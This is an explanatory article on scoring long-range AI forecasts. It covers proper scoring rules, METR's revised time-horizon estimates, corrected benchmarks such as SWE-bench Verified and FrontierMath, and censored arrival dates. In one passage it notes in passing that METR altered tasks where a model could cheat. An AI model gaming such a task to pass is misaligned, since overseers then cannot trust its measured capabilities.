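# Scoring long-run AI forecasts and separating luck from changed assumptions

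## Why one score mixes luck, wrong assumptions and changed measurements

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do and what harm they may cause, usually with a probability or a date. Researchers, survey panels, prediction platforms and think tanks publish such forecasts, many about events ten or more years away. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened, using a rule written down beforehand. Weather services and life insurers do this routinely because they observe thousands of outcomes. In AI, outcomes are few and arrive slowly, and several different causes can produce the same bad score.

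Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster gave an 80% chance that some AI system would pass a certain test by the end of 2026. At the deadline, the official results list no pass. What can we infer about the forecaster from the miss?

When a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a test by a certain date, and the forecast is scored as a miss, the forecaster may have made no mistake. Someone whose 80% forecasts are exactly right still misses one in five of them. Such a gap is random variation, or luck, because it would arise even if the forecast probabilities were right. Another possibility is a wrong assumption. The forecaster may have assumed that progress on the test would double every four months when the real figure was seven, so that 80% was too high from the start. Or a system may have passed, and the people who run the test later found a scoring error and lowered every result.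 That is a restatement, a change in a measurement because someone corrected the test or the method while the AI systems stayed the same. Finally, the meaning of the question may have changed. If the organisers swapped half the tasks for harder ones in 2025, "passing the test" now means something different from what the forecaster had in mind.

The Brier score, a common measure that squares the distance between probability and outcome, comes to 0.64 in all four cases.

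Here, a forecast is a dated statement about something not yet known, with a probability or range of probabilities. An assumption is an input the forecaster chose, such as a growth rate or the level of capability a milestone requires. The outcome is what actually happened. The resolution is the answer given by the question's stated rule, and it can differ from the outcome because the rule usually relies on a measurement, which can be wrong.

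### The kinds of AI forecast

Some forecasts give a probability to an event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave this a probability of 81% and another quarter gave it 30%. The outcome will not settle which group judged better. If AI does solve one, that will be some evidence for the first group's view, but not much, because the first group thought it only 2.7 times as likely as the second group did.

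Other forecasters spread their probability over the possible values of a number, such as the best score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) at the end of next year. They usually publish a median, a low percentile and a high percentile.

Forecasts of arrival dates get the most attention. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' predictions, was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, though Metaculus resolves its question on narrower criteria. A median of 2033 leaves half of the probability after that date, so an arrival in 2036 would be little evidence against the forecast, and a fair score needs the whole distribution.

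There are also dated scenarios, such as AI 2027, which narrate events in order and may state no probabilities at all.

### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on one measurement, the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) to the results, where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half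 the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only minutes, and METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone. The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How the gap arises in practice

METR's horizon estimates are noisy. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers wrote in a January note on its limitations (METR 2026) that the true value might as well be 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was 12 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) pointed to its interval of 5 to 66 hours and concluded that nobody could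 yet say whether the apparent acceleration was real. This noise adds luck to a forecast's score, separate from any luck in how events turn out. A forecaster who had bet on a horizon above ten hours by that spring would have won on the point estimate, but could well have lost with a different draw of tasks.

METR has revised the same figures after publishing them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Neither model had changed, and METR attributed the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance in the runs. If a forecaster had given an 80% chance to a three-hour horizon by the end of September 2025, the outcome would depend on which figures were used. GPT-5 had the longest horizon of the models released by then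 on the old figures, and it fell 42 minutes short. On the new figures it exceeded three hours by 34 minutes. In March METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The full 20% would reduce GPT-5's horizon to 171 minutes, and the forecast would miss again.

Revising past estimates can also change what is being estimated. METR acknowledged in January that its new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that it was therefore estimating a slightly different quantity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was its next large update, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes additional tasks that would take people far longer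 than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. If a 2025 forecast of "METR's time horizon" didn't name a version, somebody else has to choose which version to score it against.

The choice of measure can decide whether a forecast comes true. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that horizons on real work are much shorter than benchmark horizons, and that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR accepts part of this. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. So a forecast that AI will handle week-long software tasks by 2027 could come true on a benchmark but not in real work. Definitions matter even more when a forecast uses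 broader terms. In one expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Assumptions matter most where a forecaster extends a trend. Going from Opus 4.5's re-estimated time horizon of 320 minutes to a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes about five doublings. That would take 2.7 years at the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, but 1.2 years at the 89-day pace METR measured for the period since 2024. Both rates come from the same release, so the forecaster has to choose between them. Some choices have hardly any data behind them. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a parameter for how much faster than exponentially the time horizon will grow. According to METR's note on limitations, this parameter alone can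 move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

### Experience variance and luck

Write x for the outcome (1 if the milestone arrived, 0 if it did not), p for the forecast probability, and q for the right probability, meaning the chance that the milestone had given everything knowable at the time. Then

x − p = (x − q) + (q − p).

The experience variance, x − p, is what happened minus what the old assumptions expected. It is the sum of luck, x − q, and the error in the assumptions, q − p. For the forecaster who said 80% and saw no milestone, the experience variance is −0.8 whatever the cause.

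| Right probability (q) | Luck (x − q) | Error in assumptions (q − p) | Experience variance (x − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Nobody observes q, although the last column can be calculated. Looking for a gap of zero doesn't help either, because even a correct 80% forecast never produces one. Its gap is +0.2 when the event happens, which is 80% of the time, and −0.8 when it doesn't.

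The subtraction also assumes that x and p concern the same question, measured the same way, so restatements and changed questions have to be removed first. This doesn't require statistics, but it is possible only if someone kept the old wording and the old version of the test.

Separating luck from error is harder and is usually done with repeated trials. Luck averages out over many independent forecasts, but the effect of a wrong assumption shared by all of them does not. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 independent milestones and 60 arrive, the average gap is −0.2. Luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 in either direction, so the assumptions are almost certainly off. If a single milestone given 80% is missed, the gap is −0.8, which is only twice the 0.4 that luck typically produces. Insurers can make this comparison every year because they have thousands of policies,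 and their method, actuarial experience analysis, supplies several of the tools used below.

Knowing how noisy a measurement is can sometimes help explain a forecast miss without repeated results. METR's error bars have historically spanned about a factor of two each way, so a time horizon 30% below the forecast is no reason to abandon the assumed growth rate. A larger gap is more informative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes one for tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters' median prediction was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. By September 2026, they roughly estimated 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with an outer range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range is above 7 minutes, more than a year early, so measurement noise looks like a poor explanation,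 although the range is rough and the model had nearly exhausted the test. It is less clear whether the trend assumption was wrong, because a median forecast leaves a 50% chance of a higher result, and one model can jump ahead of a sound trend. The answer depends on how much probability the forecasters had given to a jump of this size.

A one-off event, such as the first automated AI researcher, arguably has no "right" probability. The split between luck and error therefore depends on a stated model of how AI progresses, and two analysts with different models will divide the same miss differently.

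### Why long-run AI forecasts are hard to judge

Few long-run AI forecasts have resolved. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, and note that AI experts necessarily have no track record at predicting AGI. The expert panel in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) ranked validating partly resolved forecasts among the highest research priorities. The paper's best example of a successful forecast comes from a 1995 textbook, which extended the trend in chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly picked 1997 as the year a program would overtake the best humans. But chess had an agreed rating scale, which AGI lacks, and a single forecast, right or wrong, can't prove or refute a method.

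The forecasts that do resolve are all scored against the same history. In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the central finding as nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi observed that the report moved many people towards earlier dates at once, and recalled that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If a hundred forecasters had shared that expectation, all of them would now look wrong because of one development at one company, which is much closer to one trial than to a hundred. Even that one trial is hard to judge, since METR's range starts where Greenblatt's ends and Anthropic redacted most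 of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Forecasters also revise their predictions before the outcome is known. AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The 2060 forecast will go unscored unless someone returns to it. Revisions can have mixed causes, including changes in measurement. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time it measured since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who used the new figure in a model would have predicted an earlier date, even though no AI system had improved.

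These difficulties determine the order of work. An evaluator first records the forecast with the exact question, the test version and the assumptions, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them years later. The evaluator then scores the forecast and estimates how often correct probabilities would produce a score at least that bad by chance. That estimate depends on the number of independent trials used for the score, so the evaluator counts them before relying on it. Finally, the evaluator divides the forecaster's revision into the parts due to new events, revised measurements and changed assumptions.

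## Recording a forecast so that it can be scored years later

In July 2022 Eli Lifland, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, had a median date of about 2050 for AGI, and by January 2024 it was 2038. He lists both dates in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, where he says he forgets exactly why he changed his forecast, but that faster progress such as GPT-4 was probably part of the reason. An evaluator therefore can't tell how much of the twelve-year change came from events and how much from new assumptions.

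His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, has a longer list with a different problem, which is that its dates are not all forecasts of the same event. His 2030 date from November 2020 is for a "point of no return", and his 2027 date from November 2023 is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. His 2018 median of 2070 is a later guess based on a stated 30% chance by 2040. He discloses all this in the list.

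### What goes into the record

The forecaster first dates the forecast and saves a copy of its text, model code and input data in a public archive or some other place where nobody can edit it. Each revision gets a new dated entry, and the old entry stays.

The entry needs the full probability distribution, not only a median. For an arrival date, that means a probability for each year and a probability that the event never happens. For a quantity, it means several percentiles or a named distribution and its parameters.

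The record lists each assumption with its value and its source, which may be judgement. It also needs the model's output, the forecaster's adjustment to that output and the reason for the adjustment. In Lifland's January 2026 forecasts, his own median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's output. His median for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work was a year and a half earlier than the model's. Scoring the model's output would therefore mean scoring dates that Lifland did not believe.

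The resolution rule states which number decides the question, on what day, and who reads it. It should also name the data source and its version, and say what happens if the source fails. METR warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, and one copy from 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. A question about "the longest time horizon of any model" could resolve too low because METR had not tested the best one. Sources can also stop tracking a subject, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities.

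Here is an invented entry, dated just after METR released version 1.1 of its time horizons.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and copy | 1 February 2026; text and spreadsheet archived the same day |
| Question | What is the longest 50% time horizon of any public model released by 31 December 2027? |
| Forecast | Lognormal distribution, median 310 hours, standard deviation 1.6 in natural logarithms. 10th percentile 40 hours, 25th 105, 75th 910, 90th 2,400 |
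| Starting point | Claude Opus 4.5, released 24 November 2025: 320 minutes (METR, version 1.1) |
| Growth rate | One doubling every 131 days, the rate since 2023 (same source) |
| Spread | Judgement, checked against two other published rates: 196 days gives 80 hours, 89 days gives 2,100 |
| Resolution rule | METR's point estimate on 31 March 2028, whatever its confidence interval |
| Data source | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks, data files of 29 January 2026 |
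| If METR gives only a lower bound | Score the probability that the forecast put above the bound |
| If METR changes the tasks or the method | Use version 1.1 if METR still reports it; otherwise convert, using models that METR measured on both versions |
| If METR stops measuring | Use another evaluator's run of the same tasks; if there is none by the resolution date, void the question and list it as void |

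The clause about lower bounds would soon have mattered. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the 1.1 suite nearly saturated. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The sample forecast puts about 97% of its probability above 16 hours. If METR could report only "more than 16 hours", the forecaster would get an excellent score, but it would be almost no evidence about the 131-day assumption. At that pace the horizon passes 16 hours in June 2026, so a careful forecaster would add a second question that closes before then.

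### Median, mode and mean

Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the year in which AGI arrives:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–35 | 2036–50 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. The mean is later because a few very late dates pull it up. It falls around the start of 2032 if we count only arrivals by 2050 and spread the grouped years evenly. If the forecast puts any probability on "never", the mean over all outcomes isn't a finite date, which is a good reason not to use it for arrival dates.

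The forecaster gave 77% to AGI arriving after 2027 or never, so a critic who treats the mode as the prediction would be mistaken to call the forecast wrong if 2027 ends without AGI. Quoting the mode one year and the median the next would also make the forecast appear to slip by about two and a half years, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any probabilities.

AI 2027's authors had regarded 2027 as the most likely year (the mode), not as a confident prediction. When they published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported a large delay. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's output at median parameters, and the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. The project's website added to the confusion because its default display used Lifland's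 parameters, which the articles took for Kokotajlo's view.

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Taking "2028" as the middle of that year, as the project does, that is a shift of about two and a half years. Measured from the middle of 2027, it looks like three and a half. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to January 2035, a shift of about three and a half years. Both men did push their dates back, so the papers were right about the direction. The project accepts part of the blame, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

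The model's output at median parameters can differ from the median of the full simulation. Suppose AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If we set both to their median dates, the model returns 2030. But the chance that both have arrived by 2030 is 25%, so the simulation's median is later.

These January medians are already out of date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo in November as expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. The quotation contains no probability, so 2027 could be his median, his mode or a firmer prediction. An intelligence explosion is also a different milestone from AGI. An evaluator can record the statement but can't score it without a distribution.

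### When METR changed its measurements

Even a complete record can rely on a measurement that is later revised. METR's larger task suite of January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

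METR also switched to different testing software. When it ran the old tasks on both the old and new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Much of the difference is probably chance, and METR attributes only a small part of the January changes to the software. Still, rerunning the same tasks on the same model can change its measured horizon by a third.

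The March 2026 correction was a different kind of restatement. METR fits each model's curve by choosing the horizon h and the slope β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR explains that until 3 March its program also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long and the fix lowered them. Weak models' horizons tended to be too short.

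The March fix is much easier for someone scoring a forecast to handle than the January change. It needed no new runs, and METR publishes its data and code, so an outsider can calculate the horizon with and without the fix. Undoing the January change for a new model means running the old tasks on that model, which in practice only METR can do because most of the tasks are private.

In the same March note, METR applied other defensible methods to Claude Opus 4.6, whose headline horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, which is strictly better than the model's real performance, reduced it from 12 hours to 9. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and removing them makes it steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A forecast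 of at least ten hours would be correct on the headline figure but wrong on both alternatives, so the resolution rule has to name the method as well as the organisation.

### How well METR's model fits

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

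They then held back a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Their two models beat a METR variant with one common slope on all 12 measures, and that variant had beaten METR's headline method on 11 of them. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AI models.

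METR's curve fits current models reasonably well but fits those of 2023 and 2024 rather badly. Anyone who extrapolates from a growth rate measured "since 2023" is therefore starting from the horizons that fit worst. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They give new point estimates but no new confidence intervals, so a forecaster has to get the width of the uncertainty from another source.

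METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on version 1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. It covers the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs, but treats the times people took on the tasks as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

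Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. But the analysis varied the human times and kept METR's tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, almost a fifth. A forecaster who expects to be scored on METR's data would do well to record a forecast of the growth rate as well as the level, since the rate seems less affected by changes in measurement.

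### Benchmarks that their makers retired or corrected

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, with automatic tests to check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

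One fault raises scores and the other lowers them. The bad tests affect about 82 problems, so any score above roughly 84% must include passes on problems with faulty tests. A forecast of 95% could still be resolved from the published results, but it would no longer be a forecast about writing correct code. A record could name SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, as the fallback, but it would need to include the version number because OpenAI has audited that set too.

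In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. For a forecast that AI would solve half of that tier to come true, AI had to solve 25 problems before the correction and 22 after it. A model could also gain or lose points for the same answer if Epoch had corrected the answer key.

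### The rule for restatements

An evaluator should score a forecast on the original measure if it is still available, even if a corrected version now exists. The forecaster could only study the original, and a fixed rule prevents anyone from choosing the version that gives the result they like. The evaluator should report the result on the corrected version alongside the original score, because readers who want to know what AI can do will care more about the corrected result.

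The forecast of a three-hour time horizon by the end of September 2025 was wrong on METR's old figures (version 1.0) but correct on the January ones. METR still displays version 1.0, so the evaluator records a miss and notes the January result beside it.

If the original measure is discontinued, the evaluator converts both the forecast and the outcome to one common version and publishes the results with and without the conversion. For example, version 1.1 could be the common version for a forecast on version 1.0 and an outcome on the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, provided that some models have results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1, and some have results on both version 1.1 and the November 2026 suite.

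Suppose someone forecast in October 2025 that the best model released by the end of February 2026 would have a horizon above ten hours on version 1.0. Version 1.0 has no values for models released after November 2025, so the ten hours must be converted to the newer version. METR measured five fairly recent models on both versions (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5). Their horizons rose by between 7% and 55%, with a geometric mean of 23%, so ten hours becomes 12.3. The March correction then lowers that threshold by up to 20%, to as little as 9.8 hours.

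Opus 4.6, with a horizon of just under 12 hours, passes the unconverted threshold. It also passes the converted one if the March correction lowered that threshold by at least 3%. But an evaluator who had converted with GPT-5 alone would have got a threshold of 12.4 hours even after the full 20% cut, and would have recorded a miss. The published result should therefore list the models used for the conversion. Their horizons should be close to the forecast level, because those of the two GPT-4 versions moved in the opposite direction in January, by 35% and 57%.

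If no model has results on both versions, the question is void. The evaluator still publishes the number of void questions and the reason for each, because forecasters could otherwise improve their records by voiding the questions they forecast badly.

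## Choosing and computing the score

Once the record is complete, the evaluator needs a rule that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Forecasters who know the rule may announce something other than what they expect in order to score well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described this problem in meteorology, where it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He proposed what is now called the Brier score to remove that temptation.

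### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report that the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published in 2007.

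For yes-or-no questions the proof is short. In this section, p is the probability that the forecaster believes and q is the probability that they report. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster's expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the honest report has the smallest expected penalty. Someone who believes the probability is 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 if they report 80%, and 0.20 if they report 60% or 100%.

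A simpler rule would score a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. The expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is a straight line in q, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. The forecaster who believes 80% expects 0.68 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from reporting 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the same fault with a fair die. Someone who gives a six its true chance of one in six expects a score of 0.72, and can raise that to 0.80 by reporting 5%.

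A rule that counts a forecast as right when its most likely outcome occurs is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to choose between them carefully. Applied to arrival dates, this rule would score only the mode and ignore the rest of the distribution.

### The Brier score and the log score

The log score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper: the expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), has its only maximum at q = p. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Here is what a forecaster gets for an event that fails to happen:

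| Reported probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the Brier penalty for being wrong, but it adds 2.3 to the log penalty, while improving the log score by only 0.009 if the forecast is right. The log score is therefore better where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, as it does for catastrophes. But under the log score one careless forecast of 100% can ruin an otherwise excellent record, so Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

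Published Brier scores aren't always on the same scale. Brier added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so his scores run from 0 to 2, and an 80% forecast that turns out wrong gets 1.28.

A Brier average also depends heavily on how uncertain the questions were. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but knows nothing about the others averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves their score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Anyone interested in rare AI disasters should score those questions separately.

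Strictly proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same open language model with each of five proper scores as its reward and tested each version on 965 held-out questions. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the version trained on the log score), while the log-trained version had the best log score (−0.5132 against −0.5185). These gaps are tiny, and the main comparison used one training run per reward, but they show why an evaluator should name the main score before the outcomes are known and report the other beside it.

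### Scoring a forecast of a number

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the evaluator can take the log of the forecast's probability density at the outcome. The alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

Here x is the outcome, F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of y or less, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For each possible value y, the expression in brackets is the error on the yes-or-no question "Will the result be y or less?" The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these questions. The score has the same units as the outcome, and lower is better.

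Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form, which makes it easier to see what the CRPS penalises. It is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two random draws. A forecast loses points for being far from the outcome and gets some back for having admitted a wide range. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is

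CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (x − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose several forecasters all expect a model to score 88 on a benchmark next year, with different degrees of confidence, and the model scores 81.

| Standard deviation | CRPS if the outcome is 81 | Log score if the outcome is 81 | CRPS if the outcome is 88 |
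|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 7 | minus infinity | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −3.51 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 | −3.47 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 | −3.98 | 4.7 |

For a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. The forecaster with a standard deviation of 10 does slightly better than the one with 5, because a miss of seven points was less surprising on the wider forecast. Going from 5 to 10 adds 2.5 points to the average distance from the outcome, but raises the deduction for spread by 2.8. At 20 the forecast is too vague and loses on both scores. If the outcome had been 88, the narrower forecast would have won easily. (The normal curve with standard deviation 10 also puts 11.5% of its probability above 100, which is impossible on a percentage scale. Moving that probability to exactly 100 would change the CRPS by less than 0.05.)

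Density scores can be gamed when only certain results are possible. The hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath has 43 problems, so a model can get only 44 different results. A forecaster could put a very narrow, tall spike of density on each of them and get an extremely high log score without knowing anything about mathematics or AI. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 prediction competition. The evaluator can avoid it by asking for a probability for each possible result, or by using the CRPS.

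The CRPS can rank forecasts differently depending on the unit, which matters for anything that grows exponentially. Take the sample forecast of METR's longest time horizon from the previous section, with a median of 310 hours, and an invented rival with a median of 80 hours and the same spread in logarithms. If the outcome is 160 hours, both medians are off by about a factor of two. In hours, the rival scores much better, with a CRPS of 58 against 187, because the first forecast includes some enormous values. In natural logarithms of hours, the first forecast scores slightly better, with 0.48 against 0.49. The log score avoids this problem because changing the units shifts both forecasters' scores by the same amount. An evaluator who uses the CRPS should write the unit into the resolution rule. For time horizons, the logarithm makes sense because the forecasters' own models use doublings.

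### Arrival dates that have not resolved

An evaluator often has to score a forecast of an arrival date before the event has happened. Let T be the scoring date and F(T) the probability that the forecaster gave to arrival by then. If the event happened at an earlier time t, the log score is ln f(t), where f(t) is the forecast's probability density at t, or the probability it gave to that year if the forecast was made in whole years. If the event has not happened by T, the score is ln(1 − F(T)). Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, as they do for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends.

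The AGI forecaster in the previous section gave 60% to arrival by the end of 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, the score will be ln 0.4 = −0.92. A more sceptical forecaster who gave 20% will get ln 0.8 = −0.22. The scores differ by ln 2 because the sceptic thought the observed result twice as probable, which is rather weak evidence for the sceptic's view.

Until the event happens, the forecaster who predicted the latest dates always has the best score. Someone who says that AGI will never come has a perfect score of 0 until it comes, and minus infinity after that. Interim scores also overlap, since the score at the end of 2030 already includes the wait through 2027. An evaluator should therefore publish the most recent score instead of adding up a series of them.

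*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the right-censored log score is proper if the time at which observation stops is independent of the time of the event, given the information that the forecast uses. A closing date fixed in advance meets this condition. The condition would fail if an evaluator decided to score everyone just after a breakthrough. It could also fail unintentionally, for example if the question is when the time horizon will pass a month and METR retires its test because models have become too capable for it to measure. Observation would then stop because the milestone is near, and recording only that it had not yet been reached would unfairly favour forecasters who expected it later.

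The same paper shows that a popular version of the CRPS for censored data is not proper. When the event has not happened by T, that version leaves out the forecast after T, so a forecaster can improve their score by moving all the later probability to T. In a simulated example, the true distribution scored 3.88 and a false one scored 1.65, where lower is better. If T is fixed, this can be corrected by integrating the ordinary CRPS only up to T. The resulting score is still proper because it adds up Brier scores on questions that are all settled by T.

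A question with a deadline, such as "Will a new person land on the Moon before 2030?", can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until the deadline. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open. If the average covered only the time before an early yes, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore gives the remaining time a score of zero, so a forecaster who was right may get a surprisingly small score.

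Scoring only the resolved questions is a worse mistake. If a set of AI milestones is due by 2030, nearly all the questions resolved by 2027 will be yeses, so the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities will look best. Paleka and colleagues found some of this bias in data that researchers use to test language models. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by the cutoff. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date.

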